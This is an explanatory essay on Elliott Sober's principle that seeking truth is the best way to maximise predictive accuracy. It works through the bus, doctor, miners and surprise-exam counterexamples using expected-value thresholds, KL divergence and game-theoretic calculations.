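# Sober's principle on maximising accuracy by aiming at truth: the counterexamples and the expected-divergence defence

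## What the principle says and why it is attractive

In *Instrumentalism Revisited*, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober (1999) states a general principle about means and ends, which he labels (*) and immediately calls false. It begins "If you want to maximize A and T maximizes A" and concludes "then the best way to maximize A is to try to maximize T." In the application that chiefly concerns him, A is the accuracy of predictions and T is the truth. The principle is then that if you want accurate predictions, and the true hypothesis predicts most accurately, the best way to get accurate predictions is to try to find the true hypothesis. But Sober holds that the fault is general, and that it arises as readily in choosing a city bus as in choosing a scientific hypothesis.

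A is the goal, a quantity that somebody wants to be as high as possible, and T is whatever would in fact make A highest. The if-clause grants that T yields as much A as anything could, and Sober's complaint does not depend on doubting this. Neither A nor T is a proxy for the other, as an exam mark is for what a pupil knows, so his complaint is not the common one that a proxy can fail to match what it measures.

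The phrase "maximize T" in (*) is loose, because it suggests something that comes in degrees, whereas a hypothesis is either true or not. When Sober explains the principle, he speaks instead of aiming at T and finding T, so (*) should be read as advice to look for T.

### Realism, instrumentalism and Nagel's equivalence

Sober came to the principle through an old dispute about what scientific theories are for. Instrumentalism, in its older form, is the doctrine that theories are tools for making predictions and are neither true nor false. Sober grants that theories have truth values but keeps the view that, in the end, only predictive accuracy matters in judging them. A theory's simplicity, its power to unify different phenomena and even its fit with the data already in hand count only so far as they bear on accuracy. He contrasts this with a form of realism on which the goal is to find true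 theories.

Both are claims about the goal of scientific inference, and Sober distinguishes that goal from what scientists personally want, such as to impress their colleagues. Inference has a goal in the sense that people who call one inference good and another bad are applying some standard, and we can ask which. Modus ponens (from "if p then q" and "p", conclude "q") is an excellent rule for someone who wants never to infer a falsehood from truths, but it is no use to someone who wants conclusions that go beyond the premises. Advice about method is therefore conditional on an aim, and (*) is explicitly conditional, since it begins "if you want".

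Sober (2023) later presented the two positions, in *Realism, Empiricism, Instrumentalism*, as rival claims about the ultimate epistemic goal of science, and said he was inclined to accept neither as a complete account. He thinks that scientists sometimes seek truth and sometimes seek accuracy, and that both goals are legitimate.

Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), called the difference between realism and instrumentalism "verbal". Sober takes this to mean that the two philosophies recommend the same choice in any concrete decision. Sober (2002) gives the reasoning in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*: if the true theories are the ones that maximise predictive accuracy, then seeking truth and seeking accuracy come to the same thing. This inference relies on something like (*). Without it, even if truth maximises accuracy, it remains open whether a person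 who wants accuracy should proceed as a truth-seeker would.

Nagel's own point was somewhat different. Psillos (2022), in *Re-inflating the Realism-Instrumentalism Controversy*, notes that Nagel was comparing two ways of using a theory. We can use the statement that metals expand when heated as a premise, and ask whether it is true, or as a rule for inferring "this will expand" from "this is metal and somebody is heating it", and ask whether the rule is satisfactory. Nagel thought the difference between the two questions was on the whole only verbal. Psillos disagrees, partly because, following Wilfrid Sellars, he finds it hard to see what "satisfactory" could mean for a rule of inference except that it leads from truths to truths, and then the truth of the theory explains why the rule works. The equivalence of goals is therefore Sober's reconstruction of Nagel, though a natural one, and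 it is the version to which (*) is relevant.

Testing the equivalence requires a case in which scientists think one hypothesis true and its rival false, but expect the rival to predict more accurately. If they expect the hypothesis they think true to also be more accurate, an observer can't tell from their preference for it whether they were seeking truth or accuracy.

Sober rules out two easy ways of pairing a true hypothesis with a false one that predicts better. A true hypothesis in geology will predict the economy worse than a false but serviceable hypothesis in economics, but the two don't compete, so nobody has to choose between them. Physicists may also regard a theory as true but find its equations too hard to solve, so they predict with shortcuts and idealisations. The true theory does entail predictions, but because people cannot work out what they are, they never have to decide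 which of two contrary forecasts to trust.

### Hypotheses, models and accuracy

The rest of the argument relies on five terms, most of which can be introduced with the example of a field of corn. Suppose the plants have a true mean height of 61 inches, and individual heights follow a bell curve (the normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 2 inches.

A *hypothesis* is a fully specific claim, with no number left open, such as "the mean is 60 inches and the standard deviation is 2", which is false. A *model* is a set of hypotheses that share a form and differ in the values of one or more adjustable parameters. "The mean is some number of inches and the standard deviation is 2" is a model, with one member for each possible mean. A model is true if one of its members is true, so this model is true because it includes the true hypothesis that the mean is 61 inches and the standard deviation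 is 2.

The members of a model make different predictions, so a researcher has to choose one before using the model to predict. The usual choice is the *likeliest member*, the hypothesis that gives the observed data the highest probability. If ten plants from the field average 60 inches, the likeliest member is the one with mean 60. "Likeliest" is a technical term here. It refers to the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, not the probability that the hypothesis is true. A researcher can therefore choose the member with mean 60 without believing that the mean is exactly 60.

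*Predictive accuracy* is how well a hypothesis or a model predicts, on average, new data from the same source. For a single hypothesis, such as the estimate of 60 inches, one keeps the estimate fixed and tests it against one fresh sample after another. For a model, Sober describes two steps in his 2002 paper. One uses old data to find the model's likeliest member, then uses that member to predict new data. The model's accuracy is its average performance over many repetitions of both steps, each with its own old and new data. This average therefore includes the repetitions in which an unlucky first sample leads one to pick a poor member.

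The standard score for a single prediction is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened. Scores nearer zero are better. If a hypothesis gives a coin a 0.8 probability of landing heads, it scores log 0.8, about −0.22, when the coin lands heads, and log 0.2, about −1.61, when it lands tails. If the coin is fair, this hypothesis averages about −0.92 per toss, while the hypothesis that the coin is fair scores log 0.5, about −0.69, every time.

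The gap between those two averages, about 0.22, is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* of the false hypothesis from the truth. Fatollahi (2023), in *Akaike and the No Miracle Argument for Scientific Realism*, gives the general definition, with f for the true distribution and g for the one under assessment:

D(f‖g) = E_f[log(f/g)]

The symbol E_f stands for the average taken under f, that is, over data as the world really produces them. Since log(f/g) is log f minus log g, the divergence is just the predictive accuracy of the truth minus the predictive accuracy of g. The accuracy of the truth is one fixed number, usually unknown, and it is the same whichever rival is under assessment. So to rank hypotheses from the most accurate to the least is to rank them from the smallest KL divergence to the largest. (It is a "divergence" and not a distance in the ordinary sense because exchanging f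 and g generally changes its value.)

### The argument from truth to accuracy

The simplest argument for seeking truth in order to predict well is what Sober calls the sure thing argument. Let T1 be a true theory and T2 a false one. Whatever you deduce from T1 will be true, because deduction never leads from truth to falsehood, whereas what you deduce from T2 may be true or false. So if you want true predictions, you should use T1.

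Sober finds two limits in the sure thing argument. First, it assumes that predictions are deduced from hypotheses, and many are not. The hypothesis that the mean height is 61 inches and the standard deviation 2 doesn't entail anything about the average of the next ten plants except that some averages are more probable than others. Second, it assumes that a prediction is simply right or wrong. If the true mean is 61 inches, the estimates 60.9 and 40 are both false, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Anyone who had to predict the next sample would want 60.9, because they would care about accuracy, which comes in degrees.

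Sober then supplies a case with neither limit, and here the attraction of the principle is at its strongest. The task is to predict the average height of new samples from one population. Call the true mean μ, the variance of individual heights σ² (the square of the standard deviation), the number of plants in each new sample n, and the estimate used for prediction θ. A new sample has some average s, and the error of the prediction is s − θ. Split the error into two parts:

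s − θ = (s − μ) + (μ − θ)

The part s − μ is the luck of the new sample. The part μ − θ is the mistake in the estimate, and for a given θ it is a fixed number. Square both sides and take the average over all the new samples one might draw:

E(s − θ)² = E(s − μ)² + 2(μ − θ)·E(s − μ) + (μ − θ)²

The middle term vanishes, because sample averages fall on the true mean on average, so that E(s − μ) is zero. The term before it is the variance of an average of n independent plants, which is σ²/n. That leaves

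E(s − θ)² = σ²/n + (μ − θ)²

No choice of θ can reduce σ²/n, since it comes from the scatter among the plants themselves. The other term is a square, never negative, and zero only when θ = μ. In the field described above, with samples of ten, an estimate of 61 inches has an expected squared error of 0.4. An estimate of 60 has 1.4, and an estimate of 58 has 9.4. Even the true mean does not predict perfectly, but it predicts better than any other number. (Sober himself speaks of average distance, without squaring. For a symmetrical bell curve the best estimate is the same.)

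His own formula expresses the result in log-likelihoods:

A(θ) = A(μ) − (μ − θ)²/2σ²

Here A(θ) is the predictive accuracy of the estimate θ per new plant. The term subtracted from A(μ) is the KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance and different means. For the estimate of 60 inches, it is 1/8.

Under this formula, accuracy also falls steadily on both sides of the peak, so of two false estimates, the one nearer the truth always predicts better. Someone who aims for the true mean and lands close to it will have nearly the best predictions available. Sober says that this type of problem vindicates Nagel's intuition that truth and predictive accuracy go together.

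The peak is at the truth in general, not only in the corn example or for bell curves. For any positive number x, log x is at most x − 1, with equality only when x = 1. Substituting g/f for x and averaging under the true distribution f shows that the average of log(g/f) is at most the average of g/f, minus 1. The average of g/f under f is the total probability that g gives to the outcomes that f allows, which cannot exceed 1. So the average of log(g/f) is at most zero. Inverting the fraction changes the sign of the logarithm, so D(f‖g), the average of log(f/g), is never negative. It is zero only when g and f are the same distribution.

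Hence no specific hypothesis predicts better, on average, than the true one. Fatollahi makes the broader claim that the true distribution is more accurate than any other hypothesis or any model. This covers models because a model predicts through the member with the highest likelihood, which is always a specific hypothesis. None of these hypotheses scores better than the truth, so their average score cannot either. Sober accepts this for hypotheses with no adjustable parameters. Someone who knew which one was true could do no better than to predict with it. But he denies that the same holds between models, since a false model can predict better than a true one in a routine statistical test.

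"Truth" in this theorem refers only to f, the true distribution of the observed values. A theory could get f right while being badly wrong about what produces those values. Fatollahi argues that the parts of a theory that yield predictions can be arbitrarily close to the truth in KL divergence even if its claims about what exists do not resemble the truth at all. The theorem therefore does not show that only a wholly true theory predicts best, because a false one might tie with it. This is consistent with (*), which requires only that T maximise A, not that it be the only theory to do so.

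Given the theorem, the argument for (*) looks short. Nothing is more accurate than the truth, so anyone who wants accuracy should look for the truth. We accept similar reasoning elsewhere. Suppose a farmer with 40 metres of fence wants to enclose the largest rectangle she can. A square with sides of 10 metres encloses 100 square metres, more than any other rectangle she could build, so the best way to enclose a large area is to try to build a square. If she is slightly careless and builds 9 by 11, she still encloses 99 square metres.

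### The missing step

The farmer's reasoning is good because she can build a square if she tries, and because she loses almost nothing if the result is not quite square. Neither fact appears in (*).

Inquirers often cannot choose the truth directly. Someone who wants to predict the corn cannot simply choose the true mean, but can choose a procedure, such as measuring ten plants and using their average as θ. In that case θ varies from one first sample to another, and (μ − θ)² itself averages σ²/n. The expected squared error over both samples is then 2σ²/n, which is 0.8 in the example, compared with 0.4 for someone who uses the true mean. Measuring the plants may well still be the best thing to do, but its expected error has to be calculated separately. The same distinction applies to the sure thing argument, since the advice to use T1 rather than T2 is sound for someone who can already tell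 which of them is T1.

The theorem ranks hypotheses by how well each would predict if one used it, whereas the conclusion of (*) ranks courses of action. To get from the first ranking to the second, one has to know how likely a search for T is to find it, how much A one is left with if the search fails, and how much A one could expect from doing something else. Sober objects that aiming at T may carry only a very small chance of finding T, while aiming at something else carries a better chance of a high value of A. So even if nothing is more accurate than the truth, the theorem doesn't settle whether looking for the truth is the best way to be accurate.

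## Choosing under uncertainty: the bus, the doctor and the miners

Sober sets his first counterexample to (*) at a bus terminal. You want to get as close as possible to your friend Fred's house. You know that one of the buses numbered 1 to 10 stops at his door, but not which one, and that no bus numbered 11 to 20 does. A low-numbered bus gives you a 10% chance of reaching the door, and a high-numbered bus gives you no chance. If that were all you knew, a low-numbered bus would seem the sensible choice.

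Sober then adds the rest of the map. The other nine low-numbered buses go very far from Fred's house, while every high-numbered bus stops very near it. He gives no distances, but suppose that "very far" is 10 km from the house and "very near" is 0.5 km. If you choose a low-numbered bus at random, your expected distance from Fred when you get off is

0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 km

Any high-numbered bus will leave you 0.5 km from the door. You should take one, even though you know that it will not get you all the way there.

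In (*), A is closeness to Fred's house and T is the bus that stops at his door. You want to maximise A, and T maximises it, since no other bus gets you closer. If (*) were true, the best way to get close would be to try to catch the bus to the door. You would then have to board a low-numbered bus, since only a low-numbered bus could be the right one. Because this is bad advice, (*) is false.

The example doesn't depend on averages. A cautious rider who compares only the worst results will also prefer a high-numbered bus, since 0.5 km is better than 10 km. A rider would prefer a low-numbered bus only by comparing the best possible results and ignoring the odds.

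### How likely success has to be

The bus is a special case of a general condition. Suppose that aiming at T succeeds with probability p. Success yields A*, the highest possible value of A, and failure yields L on average. Doing something else yields M on average. The expected value of aiming at T is then pA* + (1 − p)L, and this is better than the alternative only if

pA* + (1 − p)L > M

Subtracting L from both sides gives p(A* − L) > M − L. Success is worth more than failure, so A* − L is positive, and we can divide by it:

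p > (M − L)/(A* − L)

For the bus, let A be minus the distance in kilometres, so that higher values mean shorter distances. Then A* = 0, L = −10 and M = −0.5, and the threshold is 9.5/10, or 0.95. The rider's actual chance is 0.1.

The denominator is the gap between failing and succeeding, and the numerator is the part of that gap that the alternative closes. A high-numbered bus gets the rider 95% of the way from the bad result to the perfect one. Giving that up for the remaining 5% makes sense only if the rider is more than 95% sure of picking the right bus.

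The if-clause of (*) fixes only which option yields A*, not the values of p, L or M. We can therefore keep the if-clause true and choose values for these three that make aiming at T a mistake, which is enough for a counterexample.

By the same inequality, aiming at T is sensible if a failed attempt leaves you no worse off than the alternative would (L is at least M). The threshold is then zero or negative, so any chance of success is enough. The farmer who tries to build a square enclosure is roughly in this position, because her failures are slightly lopsided rectangles that still enclose more area than most of the shapes she might have aimed at instead.

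Someone might object that a sensible rider looking for the right bus would ask at the ticket office instead of boarding one at random. Asking changes p. Suppose the clerk always names a low-numbered bus and is right 90% of the time. A rider who follows this advice ends up 1 km from Fred on average, which is still worse than 0.5 km. If the clerk is right 98% of the time, the average falls to 0.2 km, and the rider should follow the advice. So aiming at T can become the best plan without any change in A or T, if the means of finding T improve enough.

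The threshold also depends on how the rider values the distances. If inconvenience grows with the square of the distance, the threshold rises to 0.9975, because being 10 km away is now 400 times as bad as being 0.5 km away. A rider with a broken ankle might instead think that half a kilometre is almost as bad as ten. If the door has a value of 1, the far stops a value of 0 and the near stops a value of v, the threshold is v. A random low-numbered bus, with its 10% chance, is then the better choice only if v is less than 0.1.

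### A doctor and two uncertain drugs

Moral philosophers had discussed decisions of this kind before Sober's paper. One well-known example comes from Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). Jackson was defending consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends on their consequences, against the objection that it can't make sense of our special concern for the people closest to us.

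Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, retells the example. A doctor, Jill, has a patient, John, with a nasty disease. One treatment is sure to cure him but will have uncomfortable side effects. Of two others, one would cure him with no side effects and the other would kill him, and Jill has no idea which is which. Feldman assigns +100 to the perfect cure, +75 to the cure with side effects, −50 to no treatment and −100 to death.

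Each of the two uncertain treatments has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100), or 0. The safe treatment has a value of 75, so Jill should prescribe it, even though she knows that one of the other two is better. An uncertain treatment would have a higher expected value than the safe one only if its probability of success were above (75 + 100)/(100 + 100), or 0.875.

Sober introduced his objection by imagining that anyone who aims at T is very unlikely to find it. But (*) can give bad advice even when the attempt at T will probably succeed. Jill has an even chance of picking the perfect cure, and it would still be wrong to try. Even if a colleague's opinion made her 85% confident that she had identified it, the expected value of prescribing it would be 85 − 15 = 70, which is less than 75.

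### The miners

Parfit (1988), in the rough draft *What We Together Do*, describes a flooding mine with ten miners trapped inside. The rescuers have to close one of three floodgates before they can find out where the miners are. The men are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. Closing Gate 1 saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B. With Gate 2 it is the other way round. Closing Gate 3 saves nine, wherever they are.

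Closing Gate 1 or Gate 2 saves five men on average (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0), so the rescuers should close Gate 3. They should close one of the other gates only if they are more than 90% sure which shaft the men are in.

Parfit cites Donald Regan, who used the same numbers in a 1980 case about two people who each have a button. The first person can push, not push, or choose a third option that overrides the second person's choice. Pushing and not pushing each produce 10 units of value if the second person does the same and nothing otherwise, while overriding produces 9 units either way. If the second person is equally likely to push or not, the first person should override, even though this cannot be the best act in the circumstances.

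Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane brought the miners case to a wider audience in 2010. In their version, which *The miners paradox* reproduces, the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one of the two shafts. If they block the shaft the men are in, all ten survive, but if they block the other, all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts half fill with water and only the lowest man drowns.

The three cases compare as follows, with distances again counted as negative:

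| Case | Chance of success, p | Success, A* | Failure, L | Safe option, M | Expected value of aiming at T | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus (km) | 0.1 | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −9 | 0.95 |
| Doctor (Feldman's values) | 0.5 | 100 | −100 | 75 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Miners (lives saved) | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 0.9 |

Parfit uses the miners to reject a proposal similar to (*), that when we lack some of the facts, we should do whatever we would most likely choose if we had them all. Closing Gate 1 and closing Gate 2 each have a 50% chance of being that choice. Closing Gate 3 has no chance, because a fully informed rescuer would always close one of the others and save an extra life. The proposal therefore rules out Gate 3, which the rescuers ought to close. Parfit concludes that we should sometimes aim for a second-best result, if it is easier to bring about or carries less risk of harm.

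### Two senses of "best"

The first reply open to a defender of (*) is that "the best way" is ambiguous. Parfit's distinction between two kinds of rightness makes the ambiguity clear. He calls an act *objectively right* if it is what I ought to do if I knew all the morally relevant facts, and *subjectively right* if it is what I ought to do given what I have reason to believe. If I have every reason to think that what I am doing will save your life, but in fact it kills you, my act is subjectively right and objectively wrong. (On Parfit's definition, unreasonable beliefs do not make an act subjectively right.)

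We can likewise read "best" in two ways. On the *objective* reading, the best act is the one that is best given all the facts. On the *prospective* reading, it is the one that is best in expectation given what the agent knows. If bus 7 is the one that stops at Fred's door, then boarding bus 7 is objectively best, but boarding any bus from 11 to 20 is prospectively best. The defender can then say that (*) is a claim about what is objectively best, so Sober's example refutes only a prospective version of it.

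The objective reading has support apart from its use in saving (*), since some philosophers hold the corresponding view of moral obligation. The way people take advice is one reason to favour it. Suppose an engineer learns that the miners are in shaft A and telephones the rescuers. She will say that they ought to block shaft A, and they will take this as the answer to their question about what they ought to do. So they seem to have been asking which act was best given all the facts, including the ones they didn't have.

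Objectivists have to explain why a conscientious rescuer who gets no such telephone call blocks neither shaft. She knows that blocking neither is not the objectively best act, so if objectivism is true, she knowingly does something wrong. Opponents of objectivism think that a conscientious person would not knowingly do wrong, and conclude that blocking neither is not wrong.

Peter Graham, who defended objectivism in 2010, replies that some wrongs are worse than others. It is wrong to let one miner drown when you could have saved all ten, but it is far worse to drown all ten. A conscientious person will accept the certainty of a minor wrong to avoid the risk of a grave one. In his later book, *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Graham explains that by "subjectivism" he does not mean the view that an act's moral status depends partly on the agent's motives.

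We can quantify Graham's reply by measuring how many fewer lives each act saves than the best available act. Blocking neither shaft always saves one fewer. Blocking a shaft at random saves either the same number or ten fewer, an average of five fewer. In general, an act's shortfall is the value of the best available act minus the value of the act chosen. The agent's choice does not affect the value of the best available act, so minimising the expected shortfall also maximises the expected value. (The defence of (*) from expected divergence relies on the same subtraction.) A conscientious person who weighs wrongs in proportion to the lives lost will therefore act just as a believer in expected value would.

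One might object that we don't usually speak of acts as more or less wrong in this way, and that the rescuer is guided simply by how much better some outcomes are than others. But what matters for (*) is that Graham's objectivist does not advise anyone to gamble. On his theory, the objectively best act is to block the right shaft, but a conscientious person who can't tell which shaft that is will block neither. Similarly, in the bus case, the objectively best act is to board bus 7, but a rider who doesn't know this should take a high-numbered bus.

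Michael Zimmerman reaches the same verdict on these cases by a different argument. *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?* (Zimmerman 2006) distinguishes three views, on which obligation essentially concerns maximising actual value, maximising expected value, or doing what the agent believes will maximise actual value. He rejects the first and third and defends a refined version of the second. On a view of this kind, Jill is obliged to prescribe the safe treatment, and she needs no excuse for not prescribing the perfect one because she has no obligation to prescribe it.

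W. D. Ross proposed an objective view of obligation in *The Right and the Good* but later rejected it in *Foundations of Ethics*, as Zimmerman recounts in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*.

Feldman objects to the common argument that we should adopt expected value because it is easier to apply than actual value. He argues that calculating which act has the best expected results is even harder than finding out which will have the best actual results, because it requires knowing every possible outcome of each act, along with its value and probability. A real doctor would also have far more than three drugs to consider. Feldman found a website that listed at least 24,000 available on prescription in the United States, and doctors can combine them and vary the doses.

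This is a good objection to the view that expected value makes ethics easy, but it does little to support (*). Sober's example specifies the options and roughly how they will turn out, so the rider has no long calculation to do. The exact figures don't matter much either. If the alternative is a 10% chance of reaching the door and a 90% chance of ending up 10 km away, the rider should prefer any high-numbered bus that stops less than 9 km from the house.

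### Whether the objective reading saves the principle

If we read "best" objectively, the best way to get close to Fred's house is to take the bus that stops at his door. But this follows from the if-clause. Nobody, including Sober, denies that if T maximises A, then having T maximises A.

The conclusion of (*) is false even on the objective reading, because it is about *trying* to maximise T. Suppose a rider tries to catch the right bus, boards bus 4, and gets off 10 km from Fred's house. Judged by all the facts, boarding bus 4 was worse than boarding bus 14. The same is true of eight other ways of trying, and only the attempt that happens to pick bus 7 is objectively best. An objectivist can say that the rider should have boarded bus 7, but not that every attempt to find the right bus would have been better than taking bus 14.

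A defender might try to derive the general obligation from the specific one. You objectively ought to take bus 7, and you can't take bus 7 without taking a low-numbered bus, so you objectively ought to take a low-numbered bus. This inference relies on upward monotonicity, the rule that if you ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, then you ought to do the other.

The corresponding inference about the miners is from "you ought to block the right shaft" to "you ought to block a shaft". *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) rejects it, arguing that if it would be morally worse for you to do something, it is not the case that you objectively ought to do it. Whether it would be worse for you to block a shaft depends on which shaft you would block. If you would block the wrong one, blocking a shaft would kill all the miners, so it can hardly be what you ought to do.

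In the bus case, then, whether you objectively ought to take a low-numbered bus depends on which one you would board. If you would board bus 4, it is false that you ought to take a low-numbered bus. Since you don't know whether the bus you would pick is the right one, you don't know whether you ought to take a low-numbered bus.

Other philosophers accept the rule, and so accept that the rescuers can know that they objectively ought to block a shaft, but hold that it would still be irrational to block one. If these philosophers are right, a rider can know that she objectively ought to board a low-numbered bus and should still board a high-numbered one. The dispute over monotonicity therefore doesn't affect whether (*) is good advice.

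The same point applies to someone who has all the facts. Suppose a friend at the terminal knows that bus 7 is objectively the best one. If she can tell you so, she should, and you should board it. But the terminal may be so noisy that she can only point to one of two platforms, the first for low-numbered buses, including bus 7, and the second for high-numbered ones. If she wants you to end up close to Fred, she should point to the second, because you would probably board the wrong bus from the first.

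### When only the exact maximum counts

The claim (*) is correct on one reading of the goal, where you want only to arrive at Fred's door and place no value on being near his house. Every outcome is then either a success, worth 1, or a failure, worth 0, so the expected value of an act is its probability of success. Since only T takes you to the door, the chance of maximising A is the chance of hitting T. In the formula for the threshold, A* = 1 and L = M = 0, so any probability above zero is enough.

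Sober accepts this. He says someone whose goal was "literally and only" to reach Fred's door should take a low-numbered bus. He also thinks real bus riders are not like this and would find the saying "a miss is as good as a mile" absurd. The same reading of the other two cases is harder to accept. It would require Jill to risk killing John because a cure with side effects counted for nothing, and the rescuers to risk ten lives because saving nine was no better than saving none.

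Some goals are all-or-nothing. If you want to open a safe, a combination with one wrong digit is as useless as one with every digit wrong, and the best plan is the one most likely to produce the right combination. Even then, (*) needs the further assumption that T is the only thing that maximises A. Suppose the safe also opens with a key, and you know which drawer the key is in. The right combination would open the safe as well as anything could, but you would do better to get the key than to guess the combination.

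Predictive accuracy is a matter of degree, so wanting accurate predictions is not an all-or-nothing goal. If only the exact truth counted, an estimate of the mean height of the corn in a field that was off by a tenth of an inch would be as worthless as one that was off by twenty inches. There would also be no reason to measure a thousand plants instead of ten, because heights vary continuously and the probability that a sample average exactly equals the true mean is zero for either sample size.

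## The surprise exam: why the least surprising day should keep some probability

In a footnote to the bus example, Sober says that (*) also lies behind a fallacy in the surprise examination problem. Chow (1998) gives the usual version in *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox*. A teacher tells her class that she will hold a surprise exam one day next week. The students argue that this is impossible. If she waited until Friday, they would know on Thursday night that the exam was coming, so a Friday exam couldn't surprise them. She couldn't wait until Thursday either, because with Friday excluded they would know on Wednesday night. The same reasoning excludes Wednesday, Tuesday and Monday. The students conclude that there can be no surprise exam, and they are completely surprised when she gives one on Wednesday.

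This kind of reasoning, which settles the last stage first and works back to the beginning, is called backward induction. Chow counted nearly a hundred papers on the puzzle by 1998, with no agreement on the solution.

Sober faults the step that excludes Friday, the last day. An exam on Friday can't surprise students who are sure that there will be an exam, but it doesn't follow that a teacher who wants to surprise them should give Friday a probability of zero.

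The footnote doesn't identify A and T, but we can easily reconstruct them by shortening the week to Monday and Tuesday. A is how much the exam surprises the students, and T is an exam on Monday. Only a Monday exam can surprise them, so T maximises A. By (*), the teacher should try to bring about T, which she can do by making Monday certain. But students who know she reasons this way will expect the exam on Monday, so it won't surprise them.

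### The game of matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin. One wins if the coins show the same face, and the other wins if they differ, so a player whose choice is predictable will lose. In *To give a surprise exam, use game theory*, Sober (1998) models the teacher and her students as playing this game. Each day she either gives the exam or doesn't, and they either expect it or don't. They want their expectation to match what she does, and she wants a mismatch.

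Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla (2008), in *The surprise exam paradox, rationality, and pragmatics*, describe Sober's model as a repeated game in which a win is worth x and a loss −x. If the teacher gives no exam on the first day, play moves to the second day, when she has to give one. The students' payoffs are the teacher's with the signs reversed. If x is 1, the teacher's payoffs for a single day's play are as follows.

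| | Students expect an exam | Students don't expect an exam |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher gives the exam | −1 | +1 |
| Teacher gives no exam | +1 | −1 |

The students know that the teacher has no choice on Tuesday, so they expect the exam and she gets −1. Suppose the payoffs for the two days are added together. Then a teacher who gives no exam on Monday gets a total of 1 − 1 = 0 if the students expected one that day and −1 − 1 = −2 if they didn't.

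Let q be the probability that she gives the exam on Monday. If the students expect it that day, her average payoff is

q(−1) + (1 − q)(0) = −q

and if they don't expect it, her average payoff is

q(1) + (1 − q)(−2) = 3q − 2

The students want her to do badly, so if they know q they will choose whichever response gives her less. If she makes Monday certain, as (*) recommends, they will expect the exam and she will get −1. If she makes Tuesday certain, they won't expect an exam on Monday and she will get −2. She does best when both responses give her the same payoff, so that −q = 3q − 2. Then q = 1/2, and she gets −1/2 whatever the students do. The students should expect a Monday exam three times out of four, because then she gets −1/2 whether she gives it on Monday or Tuesday. Neither side can gain by changing its plan alone.

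So the teacher should give Tuesday a probability of 1/2, even though she loses on every Tuesday she reaches. The exam surprises the students only one time in eight (1/2 × 1/4). Her other wins are false alarms, when the students expect an exam on Monday and she doesn't give one.

False alarms matter more to the result than Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla allow. They say that the exact payoffs don't matter as long as the teacher most prefers an unexpected exam and least prefers an expected one, and the students have the opposite preferences. But suppose that both sides care only about whether the students expect the exam on the day it takes place. The students could then expect it every day without losing anything, and the teacher could never surprise them. She has a reason to randomise only if the students lose something by expecting an exam that doesn't come.

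### Surprise as improbability

Sober distinguishes a prudential version of the problem from an evidential one, and holds that the last day should keep some probability in both. Philosophers generally call a benefit of making a prediction a prudential reason for it, and evidence that the prediction is true an evidential reason. A student who thinks there is a 30% chance of an exam on Monday may have a prudential reason to revise on Sunday as if it were coming, although the evidence favours no exam that day. The payoffs in matching pennies suit the prudential version because they give the value of right and wrong expectations. The evidential version needs a measure of surprise that depends only on how probable the students think the exam is.

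Borwein (2005), in *Maximizing Surprise*, uses such a measure, developing a suggestion by Karl Narveson. The surprise of an exam on day i is minus the logarithm of its probability on that day, given that there has been no exam so far. An event that was certain to happen has a surprise of zero, and the less probable the event, the greater the surprise. The teacher's task is to choose the probabilities P(i) that maximise the average surprise:

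−Σ P(i) log P(i | no exam before i)

Suppose the exam will be on Monday or Tuesday, and let p be the probability that it is on Monday. A Monday exam has a surprise of −log p. A Tuesday exam has none, because once Monday has passed without an exam, the probability of Tuesday is 1, and log 1 is zero. The average surprise is therefore −p log p.

| Probability of Monday, p | Surprise of a Monday exam, −log p | Average surprise, −p log p |
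|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| 1/e (about 0.37) | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The slope of −p log p is −log p − 1, which is zero when p = 1/e. The best plan therefore gives Monday a probability of about 0.37 and Tuesday about 0.63. Tuesday adds nothing directly to the average surprise, but a Monday exam can surprise the students only because they think the exam may be on Tuesday. As the teacher moves probability from Tuesday to Monday, a Monday exam becomes more frequent but less surprising, and once Monday's probability passes 1/e, the loss is greater than the gain.

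Borwein also solves the problem for any number of days. If the exam hasn't happened before the last day, it is certain to happen then, so that day's conditional probability is 1. If the best conditional probability for some day is c, the best for the day before is c times e^(−c). From Friday back to Monday, the conditional probabilities are therefore 1, 0.37, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.16. The overall probabilities are 16% for Monday, 17% for Tuesday, 17% for Wednesday, 18% for Thursday and 32% for Friday. Friday is the least surprising day but gets the most probability, and Borwein proves that the probabilities always rise towards the last day. As the number of days grows, the ratio of the last day's probability to the first day's approaches about 2.13.

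The same calculation shows that a teacher who follows (*) repeatedly makes herself worse off with each cut. With the best plan for five days, her average surprise is 0.98. If she drops Friday because a Friday exam can't surprise anyone, and the students know this, her best average with four days is 0.82. Thursday then has the same problem. Dropping it lowers her best average to 0.62, dropping Wednesday lowers it to 0.37, and once only Monday remains it is zero. The students' backward induction follows the same steps.

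How much probability the last day should keep depends on the measure of surprise. Pruss (2013) counts an exam as surprising if its probability that day, given no exam so far, is at most some threshold β. The plan most likely to produce a surprise sets this conditional probability at exactly β on every day but the last. The chance of reaching the last day of n is then (1 − β)^(n−1). If β is 0.44, which Pruss calls "very mild surprise", Friday gets about 10%, and the exam surprises the students 90% of the time. If β is 0.1, so that only a fairly improbable exam counts, Friday gets 66%. A contributor to the online discussion *bounded surprise exam paradox* points out that if the slightest surprise is enough, the teacher can make Friday's probability as small as she likes, as long as it stays above zero.

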